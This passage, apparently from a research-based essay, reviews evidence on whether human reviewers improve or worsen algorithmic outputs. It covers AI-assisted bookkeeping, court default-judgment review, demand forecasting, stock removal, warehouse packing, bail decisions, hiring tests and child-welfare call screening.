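Time spent checking a correct output is not always wasted. In IDC's survey, 71% of respondents said they would veto a system that was 99% accurate if it could not show its reasoning. They also estimated that working out how AI reached its outputs took about 26% of the time it saved them. A finance team has to justify its figures to auditors, so a reviewer who opens an invoice and confirms the code may be collecting evidence the business needs, but replacing the code with a wrong one provides no such evidence.

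### Timed reviews of court cases

An experiment on court cases gives better evidence about review times, because a computer recorded the times and the researchers knew the right answers. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and its staff must check each request against a list of legal requirements.

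Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that assesses each requirement and cites the relevant passages in the case file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases.

Students with the assistant spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, which implies about 37 seconds instead of 49. They were also more accurate, by 5.3 percentage points. They saved the most time, up to 34%, on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, which the citations helped them find.

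This does not contradict the surveys. The students with the assistant spent time checking its answers, but less than the others spent doing the whole review themselves. An accountant could likewise spend ten hours a week checking AI output and still finish sooner than by doing all the work by hand.

Students who used the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. On the debtor's address, for example, they were right 92% of the time and the assistant alone 89%. They did slightly worse than the assistant, 91% to 93%, at judging whether the request matched the original complaint. Worledge and colleagues did not find the students' overall advantage statistically significant, but there is no sign in the results that these reviewers made the assistant's output worse on average.

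Worledge and colleagues estimate from caseloads and staffing that the court's own attorneys work faster, spending an average of four minutes on a case with more than a dozen requirements. At less than 20 seconds per requirement, their pace is about the same as that of the bookkeeper in the example. In a sample of requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds that the researchers audited, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The research assistants who established the correct answers spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case.

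A bookkeeper may therefore need more than 20 seconds per entry to correct 60% of the errors. At 37 seconds, she would spend over 100 hours inspecting 10,000 entries. Bookkeeping entries are usually simpler than court files, though, and experienced bookkeepers should be faster than law students who trained for 80 minutes. The experiment also measured only the time students took to decide, not the time someone would need to repair their mistakes.

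### The insurance premium after December

The $12,000 insurance premium that the reviewer moved to Insurance Expense shows why repairs can take so long. By the end of December, the business has used one month of coverage, worth $1,000, so it should still show the other $11,000 as an asset.

| | Correct accounts | After the wrong override |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance expense for December | $1,000 | $12,000 |
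| Prepaid Insurance on 31 December | $11,000 | $0 |
| Insurance expense for each month from January to November | $1,000 | $0 |
| Total insurance expense over twelve months | $12,000 | $12,000 |

December's expense is $11,000 too high, and the business's assets and profit before tax are $11,000 too low. The expense is then $1,000 too low in each of the next eleven months, so the twelve-month total is correct. But if the financial year ends on 31 December, the error makes one year's profit $11,000 too low and the next year's $11,000 too high.

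The monthly transfer of $1,000 from Prepaid Insurance to Insurance Expense, which accountants call amortising the premium, also fails. If the software works from the balance in Prepaid Insurance, it posts nothing because the balance is zero.

If someone set up a fixed schedule before the reviewer changed the code, the software may instead keep deducting $1,000 a month from an account that no longer holds the premium. By the end of November, the business would have recorded $24,000 of expense for a $12,000 policy, and Prepaid Insurance would be $12,000 below its correct balance. If the account holds no other policies, its balance will be negative, which is easier to notice than a missing entry.

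A reviewer who spots the mistake before the December close can fix it in minutes by moving the $12,000 back to Prepaid Insurance and recording $1,000 of expense for the month. A colleague who finds it in January has to decide whether to reopen December's books. If he instead moves $11,000 back to Prepaid Insurance in January, the asset balance will be right, but January's insurance expense will be minus $10,000 after the normal monthly charge. He may then have to explain both months to anyone who compares them with the budget. If the financial year has ended, he must also consider whether the error is large enough to require a correction to last year's accounts.

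Someone who doesn't know why January shows no insurance cost could introduce a second error. She might assume the bill hasn't arrived and accrue $1,000 for it. January's expense would then be right by accident, but the books would show a debt the business doesn't owe.

### When the software learns the mistake

A single wrong override can cause many more errors if the software applies it to later transactions. Suppose the software turns the reviewer's change into a rule that codes every payment to this insurer as Insurance Expense. It will then miscode next year's renewal and any other annual policy the business buys from the same company.

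Even a correct override can produce a bad rule. If the $12,000 policy had covered the owner's house, the reviewer would have been right to record it as a payment on the owner's behalf. But a rule based on that change could charge the owner for insurance on the business's vans.

Software that learns from a reviewer's changes repeats both the wrong overrides and the good corrections. The harms are likely to grow faster than the benefits, because routine payments recur more often than unusual ones, and on the routine entries in the main example the reviewer made 90 wrong overrides and only 27 corrections.

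Suppose one in ten of her changes to routine entries becomes a rule, and each rule sets the code for five later payments. If the software would otherwise have repeated its original codes and nobody reviews the later payments, her corrections prevent about 14 errors and her wrong overrides cause 45. That adds a net 31 errors, more than the net 22 she initially removed.

*Learning from Accountants*, by Riedewald, who works with the invoice-coding company PredictAP, describes how such systems use corrections. When an accountant changes a value, the system learns that its answer was unwelcome and what she considers a better one. PredictAP retrains its system daily, so if a reviewer miscodes a premium on 1 December and a colleague notices on 31 December, the system may have been retrained 30 times in between. Reversing the ledger entry would not fix any other invoices the system had miscoded in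 the meantime.

A retrained model can be harder to correct than a rule, because a bookkeeper can read a rule and delete it but may not be able to tell which of a model's later suggestions depended on her mistake. But one wrong example among thousands may hardly affect the model.

Riedewald recognises the risk of a system learning from a reviewer's mistake, but points out that if it learns too slowly, users have to correct the same error repeatedly. A developer could require several matching corrections before the system changes its suggestions. That would filter out most slips, but not the wrong changes made by a reviewer who misunderstands prepayments and recodes every annual premium.

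He also suggests asking reviewers why a prediction was wrong. An answer such as "this one was personal" could help the system treat the payment as an exception.

He also proposes learning from weaker signals. For example, the system could treat a long time spent on a prediction as a sign of the accountant's doubt and adjust its confidence scores. PredictAP already sends invoices to reviewers when its models are unsure of the vendor, property or account. If the two were combined, a reviewer who lingered over correct codes could lower their scores and so receive more of them to check. Riedewald reports no measurements of how often systems learn reviewers' mistakes, and he has an interest in such systems succeeding because he works with PredictAP.

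### Losing the skill to review

The calculations so far assume the reviewer's skill stays the same, but years of relying on good software may erode it. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees, which they call AccComp. In 2008 the firm adopted a program to manage clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. The program calculated depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years of its use, and prepared the tax reports. This had been laborious because the country's accounting and tax rules treat depreciation differently, and someone has to track the difference.

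The program worked so well that the accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the agency asked questions, one accountant copied the program's suggested replies. The program could show how it reached its figures, but the accountants rarely looked. The firm relied on one employee to keep up with the rules and share them with the others. It encouraged the others to attend outside training but did not require it.

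In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system that could not do this work, and the employee who knew the rules soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. The old program had done this automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known the step existed.

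The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's developer to trace the differences and produce correct reports. Its accountants relearned the work through self-study, workshops and compulsory courses, and their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017.

The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had lost skills themselves. They described most of the events from memory, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an earlier paper on the same firm by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, notes that research on other workplaces has produced mixed results. One study it cites found that a company-wide planning system did not reduce employees' skills, while another found that workers knew less about the task but more about the software.

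AccComp's accountants had good reason to accept the program's outputs for those seven years. Errors in the reports had been frequent before the firm adopted the program and largely disappeared afterwards, so more overrides would probably have made the reports worse. The accountants' loss of skill became a problem only when the firm changed its software. A new tax rule or an unusual client could expose the same weakness in a firm that keeps its software.

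New staff may never learn to verify work. According to an MIT paper described in Accounting Today, people learn this skill through experience, and AI is taking over the entry-level tasks that provide that experience.

Skill loss can make both kinds of review error more common. An accountant who has forgotten how prepayments work may approve wrongly coded premiums and recode correct ones. In signal detection terms, the separation between her suspicion of correct entries and her suspicion of incorrect ones has shrunk. The table shows how the main example changes if this separation falls from 2.58 to 2.00.

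| Reviewer | Threshold | *d* | *f* | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before losing skill | 2.33 | 60% | 1.0% | 178 |
| After, with the same threshold | 2.33 | 37% | 1.0% | 224 |
| After, with a slightly lower threshold | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 267 |
| After, correcting as many errors as before | 1.75 | 60% | 4.0% | 473 |

If the accountant keeps the same threshold for overriding, she misses more machine errors. If she lowers it a little, she still misses more errors than before and also wrongly overrides more correct entries. To correct 60% of the errors again, she would have to make about four times as many wrong overrides.

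The AccComp study supports only part of this. The accountants accepted outputs without checking them and later missed errors, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not report that anyone changed a correct output to a wrong one. If skill loss causes both missed errors and wrong overrides, a manager who responds to missed errors by telling a reviewer who has lost skill to intervene more often will make the books worse. In the table, this reviewer leaves more errors than the software's original 200 at all three thresholds, and the most when she intervenes most.

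## What happens when staff override forecasts, stock orders and packing instructions?

Firms rarely find out whether a bookkeeper's override was right, because nobody establishes the correct code for most transactions. Overrides in the production and sale of goods are easier to check. If software predicts sales of 1,000 units next month and a planner changes the forecast to 1,200, the company can compare both figures with actual sales once that month is over. Researchers have used such outcomes to study people who override demand forecasts, stock decisions and packing instructions.

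Like accountants doing routine work, these staff face thousands of small decisions for which software has already filled in an answer. But sales forecasts are almost never exactly right, so a well-informed planner could improve nearly all of them. Good accounting software gets most codes right, and a bookkeeper can't improve a correct code. The studies therefore can't be used to estimate *f* for accountants, though they suggest which kinds of override tend to help.

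### Adjusted forecasts in four companies

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a study of four supply-chain companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. Each company used software to forecast demand for its products from their past sales. Staff could then adjust the forecasts for things the software had no data on, such as a coming promotion. The researchers collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers approved the changes.

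Fildes and Goodwin say that staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts, but this figure can only describe the three manufacturers. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a longer draft by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), gives 63% for the drug company, 92% for the food company and 61% for the maker of cleaning products. The retailer's staff adjusted only 14% of forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. The share for all four companies was 19%, because most of the forecasts came from the retailer.

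The draft compares the errors before and after adjustment, as a percentage of actual sales and without the most extreme cases.

| Forecasts that staff adjusted | Number | Average error, before → after | Median error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
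| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

The manufacturers' adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points overall, because the gains from lowering forecasts outweighed the losses from raising them. The median error, which a few extreme cases hardly affect, fell for both upward and downward adjustments. Most of the harm from raising forecasts therefore came from a small number of very bad adjustments.

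Some of the benefit came from the weakness of the software, and staff with better software would have had less to correct. Where the manufacturers' staff lowered a forecast, the software's average error was 46.9%, but repeating the previous month's sales would have given an error of about 41%. None of the companies had tuned its forecasting methods properly.

The retailer's forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shop needed rather than how much it would sell, which helps explain why their results look terrible. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a forecaster who raises a prediction of 500 units to 550 because the shop needs enough stock for all but the most extreme demand. That safety margin counts as an error when the figure is compared with actual sales. The forecasters caused some of the confusion by calling these figures "forecasts", and they had never worked out how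 large the margin should be. Researchers studying account codes could make a similar mistake if they judged reviewers by the tax rules when the reviewers were coding for a management report.

### Raising a forecast and lowering it

An adjustment in the wrong direction always makes a forecast worse. Fildes and Goodwin describe a forecaster who raises a prediction from 600 units to 650, and the company then sells 580. An adjustment in the right direction helps if it is less than twice the software's error. If the company had sold 620, raising the forecast to 630 would have halved the error, but raising it to 650 would have increased the error from 20 units to 30.

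At the manufacturers, 34% of upward adjustments and 28% of downward ones went in the wrong direction. Another 32% of upward adjustments and 25% of downward ones went in the right direction but too far. The researchers checked whether staff were right about an effect but expected it too soon, for instance by raising a forecast a month before a promotion began to work. If so, the next adjustment should usually have been in the right direction. But when the manufacturers' staff made an adjustment in the period after a wrong-direction one, they got the direction wrong again 33% of the time.

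Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference between upward and downward adjustments to optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. Accountants face similar pressure when a sales manager assures them that a customer is about to sign and the income belongs in this month's accounts. The accounting researchers Jen Choi and Forker argue in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* that human judgement can add value to data-driven forecasts when management controls support it. They suggest limiting the influence of people whose preferences conflict with the organisation's aims.

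The researchers measured error as a percentage of actual sales, which exaggerates the difference between upward and downward adjustments. If a company forecasts 200 units and sells 100, its error is 100%. If it forecasts 100 and sells 200, it misses by the same number of units, but its error is only 50%. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by far more, so raising a forecast risks a much larger percentage error than lowering it. The share of adjustments made in the wrong direction doesn't have this problem, and it differs by only six percentage points between upward and downward adjustments.

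Fildes and Goodwin also overstate what the manufacturers would have gained from a ban on upward adjustments. If the raised forecasts had been returned to the software's figure, the improvement in average error across all adjusted forecasts would have risen from 3.6 points to about nine. Fildes and Goodwin say it would have risen to more than 20, but that appears to be the gain on only the forecasts that staff lowered.

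### Why small adjustments add noise

Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. Fildes and colleagues split the upward and downward adjustments each into a smaller and a larger half, measuring size relative to the software's forecast. At the manufacturers, 55% of the smaller upward adjustments were in the right direction, little better than chance, compared with 74% of the larger ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63% and 79%.

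Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people tend to make large changes to a forecast only when they have good information, because senior managers will ask questions if a large change goes wrong. They make small changes for weaker reasons. Forecasters in the study could come up with an explanation for almost any movement in a sales graph, including random ones. For example, they said customers had stocked up before one price rise because of the rise, and hadn't stocked up before an earlier one because interest rates were high.

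A small change based on such a story adds noise to the forecast. Suppose software estimates a monthly electricity bill and its typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) is $1,000. An accountant moves each estimate up or down by $100 for reasons that have nothing to do with the coming bill. The variances of independent errors add, so her typical miss is:

√(1,000² + 100²) ≈ $1,005

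Her changes have made the estimates about half a percent less accurate. (In Deming's funnel, the adjustments were as large as the misses and doubled the variance.) Small adjustments can't do much good even when she is well informed. If she instead had information that let her correctly remove a predictable $100 from each miss, the typical miss would fall to √(1,000² − 100²), or about $995.

By the same calculation, information matters a great deal when changes are large. If she moves the estimates by $800 without useful information, her typical miss rises to about $1,281, but if the $800 reflects real knowledge, such as the hours of a new night shift, her typical miss falls to $600.

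The evidence that small adjustments do harm is mixed. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues report in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009) that small adjustments often damaged accuracy. But in a 2006 draft of the same study, they found that skipping the smaller half of staff's adjustments would have brought no overall improvement and would have prevented many small downward changes that were in the right direction.

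A stronger argument against small adjustments is the time they take. The drug company held 17 forecast meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time. Fildes and Goodwin thought some of the adjustments served mainly to show that the forecasters were doing their job. A consultant told them that people at such meetings change more forecasts early on and fewer later, once they are tired and feel they have done enough. The consultant's account is only an anecdote, but it fits the suggestion that bookkeepers may change entries to prove they have checked them.

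### Buyers who kept parts on the shelves

More accurate forecasts don't necessarily increase profit. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how overrides affected profit at an American retailer of replacement car parts.

The retailer used software to identify parts that sold poorly, so its stores could remove them and free shelf space. The software predicted demand for each part in each store from data such as local car registrations, the weather and the product's history. The company's buyers, who decided what the stores would stock, rejected more than half of the recommended removals. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the retailer wanted to know whether the buyers did so out of pride or because they had information the software lacked.

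The experiment ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while others, chosen at random, ignored them and removed the parts as the software recommended. Because of this random selection, the difference in profit is good evidence of the overrides' effect. No comparable experiment appears to exist in accounting, though a firm could run one by applying its reviewers' changes to a random half of the entries and later establishing the correct codes for both halves.

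Stores that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit. The overrides raised profit by more than 23% on products that were new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. If new products would have brought in 5% of the profit under the software's recommendations, for example, the overrides would have reduced profit on everything else by about 7.3%. A manager who saw only the overall loss might have banned all overrides, including the ones that helped.

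The experiment measured the combined effect of many decisions on profit, so the share of recommendations that buyers rejected does not show how often they were wrong to do so. Some of the removals they blocked would have been mistakes. Buyers overrode the software by leaving a part where it was, and they may have needed less reason to keep a familiar product than a bookkeeper needs to change an entry.

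*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a summary of a field experiment on software that recommends stock orders, reports that store managers put off orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended.

### Packers who chose a bigger box

At the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software specifies which items a worker should pack, in what order and in which box, choosing the box to minimise wasted space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that doing so increased packing time.

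In *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, a set of lecture slides summarising the study, Imdahl (2023) reports that about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box and that packing time increased by 50%. Switching may not account for all of the extra time, because an order with many oddly shaped items takes longer to pack in any box and is also more likely to make a worker want a larger one.

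Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers depart from packing instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the worker can't or won't follow the instructions exactly, or uses the freedom to do something else. For example, someone who can't fit nine items into a small box as instructed may fetch a larger one.

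The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and prescribed a larger box for those packages from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. For the packages it targeted, the new algorithm reduced switches to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, because the time saved is worth more than the extra cardboard.

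Fewer switches may explain only part of the time saved. If a switch added 50% to packing time, the fall in the switching rate from 29.5% to 23.8% would by itself reduce average packing time by about 2.5%. The rest could come from workers who would have struggled to fit everything into the smaller box but not switched. The 2.5% is a rough estimate because the 50% is uncertain.

The original box was right only if the aim was to save space. Once Alibaba counted the workers' time, a larger box was sometimes better, so some of the workers' apparent mistakes were reasonable responses to instructions that didn't account for the time needed to follow them. Something similar could happen in accounting if software splits a $90 phone bill between twelve departments and the bookkeeper posts it all to one. This breaks the accounting policy, but following it may not be worth her time.

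### Did the staff know something the system did not?

The car-parts experiment offers the best evidence that staff had useful private information. Software that relies on past sales has little data on new parts, but buyers could ask their suppliers about them. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from the original manufacturers. Those manufacturers therefore learn which parts are selling before independent retailers do, and some of them also supply the retailer in the experiment. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers frequently discussed this kind of information.

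But the software also performed worst on new parts, so the buyers might have improved on it there using ordinary knowledge of cars, even if no supplier had told them anything. The published results don't separate these explanations. Doing so would require a record of what each buyer knew about each part.

Forecasters also had private information, mostly about promotions, price changes and the weather. A planned promotion is a broken leg in Meehl's sense, a specific fact that justifies departing from the formula. The four-company study did not directly measure how good the forecasters' information was. The 2006 draft used the size of an adjustment as a stand-in, assuming that people make large changes only when they trust their information. The researchers could not test that assumption against what staff had known at the time, because none of the four companies kept an effective record of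 the reasons for adjustments.

More recent research casts more doubt on the value of forecasters' information. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones, particularly large ones, usually helped. The researchers found only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Forecasters seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. Because the study reanalysed existing data, it shows that the pattern extends beyond the original four companies but provides little evidence about forecasters who work with the latest software.

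Sun and colleagues accept that some departures were improvements because packers could see and handle the items, which the algorithm could not. But knowing that the items won't fit easily is knowledge about the effort involved, and a box chosen on that basis won't always be better for the company.

Results from two other settings are also mixed. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments at Zalando, a European online retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Some overrides improved the company's results and others harmed them, and the researchers could partly predict which. Imdahl describes her own research, in which planners reviewed a system's recommended orders and changed only 3.5% of them. She and her colleagues selected the orders where a change seemed most likely to add value. Planners changed 5.9% of these orders, and 47% of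 the changes were improvements.

For accountants, a payment to a new supplier is probably the closest match to a new car part. The software has no earlier payments to copy, and the bookkeeper may know from the owner what the business bought. Monthly rent is more like a mature part, since the software has many earlier payments to copy and the bookkeeper seldom knows more about it. A firm could test this by checking a sample of overrides against the correct codes and comparing the results for new and regular suppliers. If private information explains the good overrides, they should be more common among payments where the bookkeeper had an invoice or a message that the software lacked. If they are just as common where both had only the same bank line, the bookkeeper is probably making up for weak software, and her advantage will shrink as the software improves.

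## What happens when officials, employers and doctors override algorithms?

A company can compare a sales forecast with actual sales whether or not a planner changed the forecast. Courts and employers often can't check their decisions this way. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended for release, nobody finds out how he would have behaved if released. Researchers have worked around this problem and found mixed results. Most judges in one American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while call workers at a child-welfare hotline often noticed when a risk score was wrong.

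### When a decision hides its own result

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome that would show whether a decision was right. American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts, they see an algorithm's estimate of the risk of misconduct, which usually means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

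| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | What anyone can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Whether the defendant misbehaved |
| Release | Detain (an override) | Nothing |
| Detain | Release (an override) | Whether the defendant misbehaved |
| Detain | Detain | Nothing |

A simple remedy is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that this fails if judges also act on facts the score leaves out. Suppose two men have the same score, and the judge detains the one who has threatened a witness. The released man's good behaviour is little evidence of what the detained man would have done. Treating them as equally risky makes the algorithm look better than it is, because it would have released both.

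When a reviewer changes an account code, someone can check later whether the change was right because the invoice still exists, though firms seldom do. Some other finance decisions can't be checked this way. If software approves a customer for credit and a manager refuses, nobody learns whether the customer would have paid.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The algorithm recommended detaining the riskiest defendants, about 16% of them. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. The law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which gave the researchers a clear standard for evaluating their decisions.

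A judge can disagree with an algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people, or because she thinks different people are dangerous. To isolate her skill at spotting danger, the researchers compared her results with the algorithm's at the same release rate. Suppose she and the algorithm would each release 80 of 100 defendants, and 70 of those would be the same people. If three of her other ten misbehave and only one of the algorithm's other ten would have, her overrides have added two cases of misconduct.

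Judges had jailed some of the defendants the algorithm would have released, so the researchers could not observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. To estimate this, they used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so that every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to the rate for the whole low-score group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8%. The researchers repeated this with different score limits to estimate how the algorithm would have performed at each judge's release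 rate.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% or so beat it. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

The 90% figure held up when the researchers changed how they extended the line, counted only violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The comparison with random choice is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 97%. All these results depend on the random assignment of cases. Without random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

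Other research is less critical of judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which Rambachan used a different dataset and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. They also describe a randomised trial of another risk tool, in which judges followed its recommendations about 70% of the time. The tool did not significantly change how often their decisions proved too harsh or too lenient. A related analysis found that the tool's recommendations on their own were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, so overriding such a tool may well be sensible.

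### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues could not tell the better judges from the others by how often they overrode the algorithm. Experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict performance either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers had no firm explanation.

The differences between judges persisted over time, so they were not just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one percentage point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half.

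To find out what the better judges did differently from the others, the researchers built a model of each group's decisions using only the facts the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost identically, so both groups must have used those facts in much the same way. But the better judges outperformed their model, while the others did worse than theirs. The better judges had apparently gained something from private information, whereas the others would have done better to apply their usual habits to the shared facts and ignore everything else they knew.

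Both groups of judges saw the same kind of report on each defendant, which listed details that the algorithm didn't use, such as home address and signs of mental illness. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. In a survey answered by 28 judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic facts such as race.

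The judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial at home, her release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over her next four shifts. The extra detentions were mainly of people whom the algorithm rated as low risk, and misconduct among those released hardly changed. The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points and the better judges' rose by 0.2, though the difference between the groups is only borderline statistically significant.

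These comparisons probably understate how good the best judges were. The researchers put judges in the "better" group unless there was at least a 90% probability that they were worse than the algorithm, so the group included some judges who were probably slightly worse. But the researchers sorted judges by the same results they then compared, so luck may account for part of the gap.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges soon returned to their earlier behavior, and misconduct rates barely changed. The threat of losing office made them override less often, but it didn't help them choose which recommendations to override.

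### Managers who hired against a test

Employers face selective labels too, because they never see how a rejected applicant would have performed. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

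The researchers measured how long workers stayed. Half left within 99 days, and early departures were expensive because firms paid for training in the first weeks of each job. After a firm introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer than comparable workers hired without it, so the test that managers were overriding contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. They then divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with those applicants. If four greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, a manager who hires one green and one yellow makes three exceptions, because he has chosen the yellow over three greens. Hiring both yellows would have made eight, the maximum, so his exception rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The average rate was 22%.

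Managers who made more exceptions to the hiring test hired workers who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) was associated with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter, or about a week less for a worker who would otherwise stay 99 days. If managers had overridden the test only when they knew better, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

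The researchers could also observe outcomes for some applicants whom a firm passed over one month and hired later. Greens whom managers had passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference.

This evidence is weaker than the bail study's because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. The researchers also couldn't see job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow applicant would appear to have overruled the test. The result held among groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely, but some green applicants may still have refused offers.

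Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired faster workers, which might have made up for shorter stays. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires. They caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs. The managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

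### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county introduced software that gives each call a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's past contact with public services. If the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the software flags the call for investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override the flag.

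A fault in the software sometimes replaced facts about a family with zeros, so workers saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses this fault as a natural experiment. The researchers recalculated the scores from the correct records and compared them with the ones workers had seen. This avoids the worst of the selective-labels problem, because a recalculated score exists for every call, whether or not anyone investigated it.

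Workers often acted as if they had seen the correct score. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Among calls whose correct score would have triggered a flag, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

Call workers did less well with scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, but they also overrode 34% of all flags, so they were only moderately more likely to override a flag when it was mistaken. A bookkeeper who was that indiscriminate would make the results of software that is right 98% of the time much worse. But a call worker who overrides a correctly calculated flag is not necessarily making a mistake, because the score leaves out what the caller said, and a family at high risk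 may already have had a recent investigation.

The recalculated score is a better prediction, but it can also be wrong about a child. For the calls that workers investigated, the researchers could check whether the county then opened a case to help the family. Among those with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the calls whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. That suggests the workers had recognised families who needed help, though these figures don't cover the calls they turned away.

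The researchers give several likely reasons for the workers' success. Workers heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records in a separate system, which still held the correct facts that the software had replaced with zeros. They had also learned to judge calls before the software arrived. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and the study does not show whether new staff who have always had a score would be as good at noticing a wrong one.

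### Advisers who knew their students

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, examined whether college advisers had useful private information. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, 520 students received intensive advising, supported by software that warned of academic trouble, while 517 received ordinary advising. The first group had better grades after four years, and more of them had graduated after six.

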